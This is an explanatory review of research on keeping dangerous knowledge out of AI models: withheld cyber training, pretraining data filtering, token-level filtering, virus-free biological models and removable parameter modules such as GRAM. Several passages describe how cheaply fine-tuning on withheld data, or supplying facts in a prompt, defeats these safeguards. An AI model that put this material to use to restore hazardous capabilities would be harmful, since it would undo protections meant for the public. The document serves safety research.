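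If Mythos 5 did have targeted cyber training, then leaving it out probably weakened Opus 5's ability to write exploits, but not its ability to find flaws. If Mythos 5 had none, its 221 Firefox exploits must also have come from more general training. We could then learn nothing from its lead about the benefits of withholding cyber training, and the case that general training carries over to cyber skills would be even stronger.

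The two models may also differ in size. Anthropic charged half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stricter filters, which suggests Opus 5 is smaller. A smaller model might retain fewer exploitation techniques from pretraining even if it does as well on most other tests.

Biology offers a useful comparison, because Anthropic reports no decision to avoid biology tasks in training Opus 5. If Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 in biology by as much as it did in writing exploits, some general difference between the models would be the likeliest explanation. On short tests it didn't trail at all:

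- On questions about virology that include images, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Opus 5 therefore closed 133% of the gap.
- In designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better.
- In predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

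These results favour an explanation specific to cyberattacks, such as the missing training. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the stronger model for biology, because Opus 5 did badly in longer projects. In one trial, the models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt, after giving up on telling the two proteins apart. In another attempt it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Both times it got caught up in checking its own work.

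The same weakness could explain the missing exploits, since an exploit can also take hours of work with many dead ends. Results from ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn 869 known flaws into working exploits, fit this explanation. The blogger thezvi observes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 did well with a two-hour limit but fell behind Mythos 5 when both had six hours. However, the protein trial was very small, with one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5. Its result is also somewhat at odds with AISI's finding that Opus 5 could carry out long network attacks about as well as the Mythos models.

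It would be much more informative if Anthropic trained two copies of Opus 5 that differed only in whether they practised cyber tasks, and published a list of those tasks. It would also help to fine-tune the copy without cyber practice briefly on exploits before testing it. Zhang and colleagues found that model rankings followed general ability more closely once every model had the same preparation, so Opus 5 might catch up with Mythos 5 after a little practice. Outsiders can't easily find out because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, but the answer would matter a great deal if somebody stole them.

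### What happened with later models

Mythos 5.1 extended the lead over Opus 5 in early September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released.

Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 closed the gap. It performed at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Since Mythos 5.1 was at least as good as Mythos 5, the Opus line had caught up with Mythos 5 about 15 weeks after that model's release.

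It is unclear whether Anthropic was still withholding cyber training. In its summary of Opus 5's cyber results, the company described the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", but the equivalent summary for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. The short training descriptions of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub don't mention cyber tasks either (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic kept to the policy, leaving out the training delayed the capability by 15 weeks at most, but if it dropped the policy, new cyber training could explain the catch-up.

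Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released in late September, offers some evidence that one model can be much better at coding than another without being much better at hacking. It scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 52.3% for Opus 5. Yet Anthropic considers its cyber capabilities only comparable to those of Opus 5, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*. This evidence is limited, because "comparable" is a loose description and Terminal-Bench is only one coding test. Anthropic still judged the model capable enough to need the kind of cyber filters it had previously reserved for its most capable models.

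## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out by filtering the training data?

Anthropic seems to have left cyberattacks out of only the post-training of Opus 5. Data filtering acts earlier, by removing dangerous material from the pretraining text, so that later training has less dangerous knowledge to bring out. In experiments on language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, filtering weakened the targeted knowledge with little effect on other abilities, and further training took longer to reverse this than to reverse the effects of methods applied after pretraining. But someone who has the missing documents can still train the knowledge back in cheaply, and a model can use facts it finds in a prompt or a web search.

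### How a filter works

The developer first has to define what the filter should remove. "Dangerous biology" is too vague for software to apply, so the developer collects examples of documents to remove and documents to keep. The documents to keep have to include plenty of harmless biology, or the filter may remove the whole subject.

The developer next runs a simple search for technical terms, because a training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents and running a good classifier on all of them would be slow and expensive. Most documents contain none of the terms and stay in the corpus. The rest go to the classifier, a small model trained on the examples, which scores how likely each document is to belong to the target. The developer sets a threshold, removes every document that scores above it and trains the main model on what remains. Researchers also train a second model on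 the unfiltered corpus to find out what the filter changed.

Mistakes add up across the two stages, because a dangerous document that the screen misses never reaches the classifier. If the screen catches 95% of the dangerous documents and the classifier catches 90% of those, the full filter catches only 85.5%.

The choice of threshold is harder than it looks. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous, 3 million are harmless biology and the rest concern other subjects. A developer tries three thresholds (all the numbers are invented):

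| Threshold | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless biology removed | Other documents removed | Dangerous share of what was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40,000 (40%) | 60,000 (2%) | 9,690 (0.01%) | 46% |
| Medium | 10,000 (10%) | 450,000 (15%) | 96,900 (0.1%) | 14% |
| Low | 1,000 (1%) | 1,800,000 (60%) | 969,000 (1%) | 3% |

Dangerous documents are so rare that even a good classifier removes mostly harmless ones. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches another 9,000 dangerous documents but also removes about 2.2 million harmless ones, or nearly 250 for each dangerous one. At the low threshold, the filter removes only 3% of the corpus but 60% of the biology. It is hard to know how much the last 1,000 dangerous documents matter, since they might repeat facts found everywhere, or one of them might contain the step that an attacker needs.

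### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filter targeted a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, the material behind the biology questions in WMDP, which is the test of hazardous knowledge that Bair and colleagues also used.

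The researchers built the list of terms by having a language model extract key words from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the list had about 6,000 terms and the corpus had over 400 million documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the screen for these terms. Any document with two or more of the terms could go on to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

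The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed every document that failed the screen, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The weak filter worked the same way in pretraining, but in the final phase it used the classifier to keep harmless documents that had failed the screen, so it removed only 5.0% there. Both filters resemble the low threshold in the invented example, because the researchers preferred losing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones.

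A model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50%. They therefore made two harder tests. One kept the 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, measured how probable the model rated each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

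On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they did clearly worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Filtering did not noticeably reduce common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge outside biology.

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking once the researchers tampered with the models. They fine-tuned each one on the documents that had defined the target, for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the parameters) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught the models nothing about the target, quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had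 no effect on the filtered models. Circuit breaking had apparently left in place knowledge that the filtered models never acquired.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a lot. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and they concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand for little more. They expect getting the data to be harder, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This is a good reply if the knowledge is secret or scattered, but much weaker if the missing documents are published papers.

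O'Brien and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' knowledge further by training them on false information. They had Claude rewrite the biothreat documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the final phase of training. This didn't clearly help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models pick up cues for guessing the answers.

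### Filtering words instead of documents

A long article about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. A document filter has to either remove the whole article or keep the sentence, and a model can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

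Their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities, so the researchers withheld medical knowledge instead and tried to retain knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. To label tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can roughly describe, such as references to health. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with weaker signs of medical content, so that it covered all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to software.

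Rathi and Radford tried two ways of withholding the medical tokens. Masking keeps the tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each token with a blank. Removal suppressed medical knowledge more, but it left gaps in the text.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation that the filtered model had used. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster with size than filtered ones did.

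The largest models with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams. When they wrote their own answers to health questions, they were correct less than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They got slightly worse at biology, but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities. The researchers also compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of ability in medicine, token filtering consistently harmed ability in biology less than document filtering did.

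Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it would be to restore the knowledge, which the figure of 7,000 does not measure. They fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as one treated with a leading unlearning method, but the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering. They used a bigger model, a stricter filter and a different target, any of which could explain the gap. Rathi and Radford did find that filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

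During pretraining, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal training on a filtered corpus with updates that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone did.

Labeling errors weaken both kinds of filter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing far more text. A large enough model may still learn from what is left about the subjects the developer wants to keep, but its general performance suffers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead deals with imperfect labels by confining the unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer can erase.

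Filtering medical knowledge out of the training data can make a model better at recognising and declining medical questions, depending on how the filtering is done. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

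### What developers have done

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, ranging from a list of names to a large model with written instructions. The large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was slightly more accurate than the small fine-tuned classifier but too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they chose the classifier.

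The filter lowered the trained model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. It therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Chen and colleagues found that filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. But it removed only a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on hazardous questions, and that advantage was small to begin with.

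They also combined the small classifier with Sonnet in a two-step filter. Sonnet had been the most accurate of the six classifiers in their tests, yet the model trained with this filter did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained with no filter. The researchers had tested the classifiers on documents written by language models, and they suspect that real pretraining documents were too different from those. A developer who judged a filter only by its classifier's accuracy could easily choose the wrong one.

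OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it filtered for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI then imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger model on biology and cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either area.

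An unfiltered gpt-oss might have stayed below that level too, so this doesn't show that the filter worked. Casper and colleagues cite research by Wallace and colleagues that found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective. They point out that such results are hard to compare with the successes because companies often don't report how much data they filtered. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

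A developer's statement that it filters its training data may also refer to filtering unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detectors tailored to individual harms for future training.

### Models trained without viruses

Developers of biological models can more easily identify what to filter out, because databases already label which sequences come from viruses. The training data for Evo 2, the successor to the DNA model Evo, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

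Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could close the gap in Evo 2. They fine-tuned the model on a group of viruses but held back one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted that species' genome about as well as harmless DNA. The gap was much harder to close when they held back a whole genus, a broader group of species. In one virus family, a measure of prediction error fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps, and in another it barely changed after 2,000.

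They then compared the model's predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins with laboratory results. The correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, close to that of a model trained without a filter. Even without fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues got 0.159 by fitting a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activity. The filter had weakened the model's own predictions, but the model had still learned patterns from other organisms that were useful for viruses. A correlation of 0.16 is modest, and the researchers do not think it makes the model a real threat.

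Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was unclear how much the filter had achieved. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison possible by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the data.

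Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected how well they predicted other proteins. As with Rathi and Radford's language models, the effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071, or 36% as much, with filtering. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Much of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best.

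Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose steeply with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but biological models are usually small and their developers often publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100.

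Fine-tuning on permitted data also improved performance in the withheld field. After Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its predictions for viral proteins closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind.

### Broad fields and narrow targets

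The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against harmful capabilities in broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues similarly judge that removing an entire field of science or engineering from the training data can create a durable safeguard, while filtering against simple tendencies, such as using toxic language, or against niche scientific topics does not.

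O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works less well on propensities than on knowledge. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never trains on those documents is unlikely to produce it. But being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can form an insult from common words. A model may even need examples of toxic text to recognise and avoid it. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained on text filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text.

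Niche topics are hard to keep out for a different reason. Closely related material stays in the training data, and a model can learn from that instead. Evo 2 could make up for a missing species by training on its close relatives, but it had much less to learn from when a whole genus was missing. A filter that removes a whole field also removes the related material.

In protein models with 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues compared removing only the proteins of viruses that infect people, 0.11% of the data, with removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. The broader filter removed 42 times as much data but had only 1.6 times the effect on performance on viral proteins. The damage was mostly limited to the virus families they had removed. A narrow filter can therefore lower a model's initial performance quite efficiently, but it is less clear that the gap would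 last once someone trained the model on related material.

Hacking may be the hardest ability to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that overlap this much with useful ones. The language-model experiments above withheld facts about biology, medicine or weapons, so their success is only weak evidence that filtering would work for hacking.

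### Costs and side effects

Filtering adds little to the cost of training. O'Brien and colleagues processed their whole corpus in about a day and a half on 80 chips. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering changed predictably with model size, so a developer could test several filters on small models before paying for a full training run. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that the trend might reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

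Text in other languages is a harder problem. A list of English terms won't catch a Russian or Chinese paper on the same experiment, and a classifier trained on English examples may miss it too. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with extending filters to images and other kinds of data.

Many scientists would object more to the loss of useful knowledge. A filter broad enough to remove the hazardous ability could make the model a poor assistant for vaccine research, but a narrower one may leave too much of that ability. In the final phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues reduced the damage by replacing the removed documents with biology documents that the classifier had approved. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer would not have to train the second model from scratch, because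 most of the filter's effect comes early in pretraining and the missing subject could be added afterwards. This would work if the filtered model stays on the developer's servers, but if its weights are public, outsiders could add the subject back too.

Filtering also faces a political objection. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same methods can remove historical events or political views. Keyword lists are enough for specific facts, and classifiers can remove more abstract ideas. Someone who altered a public dataset could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing the removed documents would let outsiders check for this, but it would also show attackers which documents to read. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept the removed documents private as a precaution.

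### Looking the answer up

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions so that a non-expert could hardly answer them alone but could easily answer them with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the models trained on filtered data answered well.

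Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because it disrupted the model's handling of biothreat text wherever the text came from. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either method alone. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

Their reply is that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is convincing when one abstract contains the whole answer, but less so when the task is to find twenty papers, notice which ones disagree and work out a procedure. People increasingly use AI agents for this kind of work. A filtered model might still be worse at it, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models also search better in fields they know.

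Rathi and Radford see a remaining benefit in that a model without the background knowledge would have to retrieve it and reason through it at length, giving monitoring software more chances to detect a dangerous request. The developer could also control which sources the model may search, and open a database of sensitive biology only to approved researchers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Both measures work only if the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to any source without a monitor.

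## Can a capability be confined to a removable part of the model?

A filter has to find the dangerous documents before training, and the model is trained on any it misses. Filtering also produces what Anthropic calls "one model with one fixed set of capabilities". To offer a version with advanced virology to a vetted laboratory and a version without it to everyone else, a developer has to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest systems.

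Localisation is meant to solve both problems by steering what the model learns from dangerous text into parameters that the developer can remove. In experiments on models with up to 5 billion parameters, this method removed the chosen knowledge about as well as filtering, and much better when many labels were missing. But researchers have measured the removal almost entirely by how well the models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of what the models could help someone do.

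### What happens in a training step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic method in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, the program adjusts every parameter according to its gradient, the effect that a small change in it would have on the model's error in predicting the text. Gradient routing adds a mask that controls how far each parameter may move. In its simplest form, the update is

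$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is one parameter, $L(x)$ is the error on passage $x$, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $m_j(x)$ is the mask. A mask that is always 1 gives ordinary training.

Suppose a developer wants to withhold virology, and the next passage is about how influenza viruses attach to cells.

1. The whole model, including the removable part, predicts the words.
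2. The program calculates the error and the gradients.
3. The mask is 1 for the removable parameters and 0 for all the others, so only the removable ones change.
4. The next passage is about medieval farming. The mask is 1 everywhere, and both parts of the model learn from it.

At the end of training, the developer deletes the removable part. Cloud and colleagues then briefly trained the rest of the model on permitted text to repair the damage from the deletion.

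### Why unlabelled text may end up in the same place

The argument for routing the labelled virology passages, when deleting them would be simpler, depends on what happens to the passages that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the removable part absorbs much of what the model learns from these. Training on the labelled passages first builds up useful knowledge of viruses in the removable part. When the model then trains on an unlabelled passage about viruses, that part is switched on and already helps to predict the text, so the error is smaller and the other parameters have less to learn.

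Their experiments partly support this. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the signal that passes between layers. After training, that position was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

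In a third test, on a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the removable part at first damaged the model's predictions of general text more than its predictions of virology. They repaired the model with general text and then retrained it on two virology documents. Its error on virology remained 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 for general text. The gap was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the deleted part had held more than those words.

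An older method that gives each field its own module and runs only one module at a time showed no absorption. This fits the explanation, because a removable part can take over work from the rest of the model only if the two run together.

### Removing Spanish

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking. The original masks block gradients as they travel back through the layers, which also distorts the updates to other parameters. The new version calculates every gradient normally, then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. It also switches off the removable part for some of the text known to be harmless, which trains the rest of the model to work without it.

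| Training text | Removable part while predicting | Changes removable part? | Changes the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as withheld | On | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as permitted | Off | No | Yes |

The researchers tested the method on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the withheld capability. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much the rest of the model had learned from them:

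$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

Filtering has a leakage of 100%, because the model learns from unlabelled text just as an ordinary model would. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

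Filtering could match this only when every Spanish story was labelled. But masking made the model learn English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model finished training about as good at English as a filtered model was 80% of the way through.

Spanish is also easy to isolate, because nearly every word of a Spanish story is a clear cue for the model to use the Spanish parameters. But a paper on making a virus spread more easily shares most of its vocabulary with a paper on vaccines. The researchers also simulated labelling errors at a chosen rate, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, which might be the kinds that the removable part absorbs least well.

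### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* used labels from a real classifier. The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles about medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, but the labels didn't mark it. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

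The researchers expressed the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model could do equally well with 95% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because they spent the time saved on biology training on other subjects.

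Masking removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it removed only a little more biology and did much more damage to neighbouring subjects. Whether the extra removal is worth that damage depends on how much harm the last few percent of the biology knowledge could do. The researchers think it could matter in leading models, which may learn a lot from a few examples that a filter misses.

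They also fine-tuned the models on biology until each matched an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps after masking or strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering, and only 50 after a leading unlearning method. In a comparison that adjusted for general ability, the masked model at first relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one, so masking may have just hidden some of the knowledge.

A developer who wants two versions of a model also needs the full version to be good at biology. Before deletion, the masked model had a biology penalty of 85%, probably because so few parameters were allowed to learn the subject. Looser masks reduced this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was then 88%, so the model retained more biology knowledge than it did with the stricter masks.

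### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed a method for keeping both versions in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer contains a large core that always runs and a small module for each dual-use field. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

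where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the layer, $E_i$ is the module for field $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

On a virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Letting the core learn more from virology texts makes the full model better at virology, but also leaves it with more virology ability when the module is off. On ordinary text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

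The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The researchers trained them on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared GRAM with these alternatives:

- **Filtering**, with a separate model for each profile.
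- **Separately fine-tuned branches**, which start from a model trained only on general text. One version fine-tunes a full copy of the model for each field. The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each field.
- **Unlearning**, with a method called MaxEnt that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the withheld text.

GRAM and the adapters came close to filtering, both in the capabilities the models kept and in those they lost. Filtering took five times as much training to produce the five profiles in the comparison. Full copies also worked well, but the developer would have to store and run a separate model for each field. The effect of unlearning mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each withheld field.

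A smaller experiment, on children's stories with four withheld topics, shows the same pattern. A score of 1 means performance equal to that of an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means performance equal to that model's halfway through training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics withheld | Withheld, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
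| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for withheld topics look high because a model that has never trained on stories about aliens can still predict most of the words in one. The filtered model's 0.78 is therefore a realistic target. The adapters' lower score is not clearly better, because their general ability also fell.

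GRAM had a much larger advantage when the researchers removed half the labels. In models with 400 million parameters, its average score on the withheld fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as ordinary text, while GRAM ran and updated every module on it. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

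The researchers also trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones in the withheld fields, and GRAM models did so at nearly the same rate. The trend is less certain at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, because each size had only one training run. They also changed a detail of GRAM's training at 5 billion, which made the virology module stronger than intended.

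### Many profiles from one training run

Each module can be on or off, so a model with $k$ modules has $2^k$ possible profiles. The four modules in the main experiment give 16, ranging from no dual-use fields to all four. A developer using filtering would have to train 16 models to offer the same choice.

This only works if the modules don't interfere with one another. GRAM's virology score was about the same with only the virology module on as with all four on, although the model had never trained with all four on. The adapters did worse when several were on at once. In the children's stories, GRAM also kept topics separate with as many as 20 modules, which would allow over a million profiles, though the researchers tested only a few. A module can also be partly on. As the researchers raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the model's ability in that field rose smoothly and its general ability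 stayed the same.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided a model much more finely in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and an article's title determined which 100 neurons from the pool were active for that article. The model lost most of the facts that appeared only in an article when that article's neurons were turned off. It kept facts that other articles also contained or that it could infer from them, as a model retrained without the article would.

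That works for removing a copyrighted article but is much less useful for removing a dangerous ability. If twenty papers describe a hazardous technique, switching off one of them leaves the technique in the shared neurons. The developer could treat all twenty as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven Harry Potter books. With that source off, fine-tuning restored the books no faster than it taught them to a model that had never trained on them. But someone still has to find the twenty papers, and the model will keep whatever it can infer from permitted text.

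The modules also create a security risk that filtering avoids, because a filtered model never learns the dangerous knowledge. A developer can delete the modules before publishing the weights, but someone who steals the complete model gets that knowledge too.

### Size, later training and general skills

Nobody has shown that localisation works in a leading model. Some Anthropic researchers worked on GRAM, but the company had not applied it to a production model when the paper appeared in July 2026. The largest GRAM model was trained on about 100 billion tokens and was too small for a serious test of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

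It is also unclear whether the separation survives post-training, which Roland and colleagues say could either strengthen or weaken it. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a model's performance in coding and science, so training the core on permitted tasks might help it make better use of any dangerous knowledge left there. If the modules are on during this training, some of their knowledge could also move into the core. If they are off, the full version may not work well once they are turned back on.

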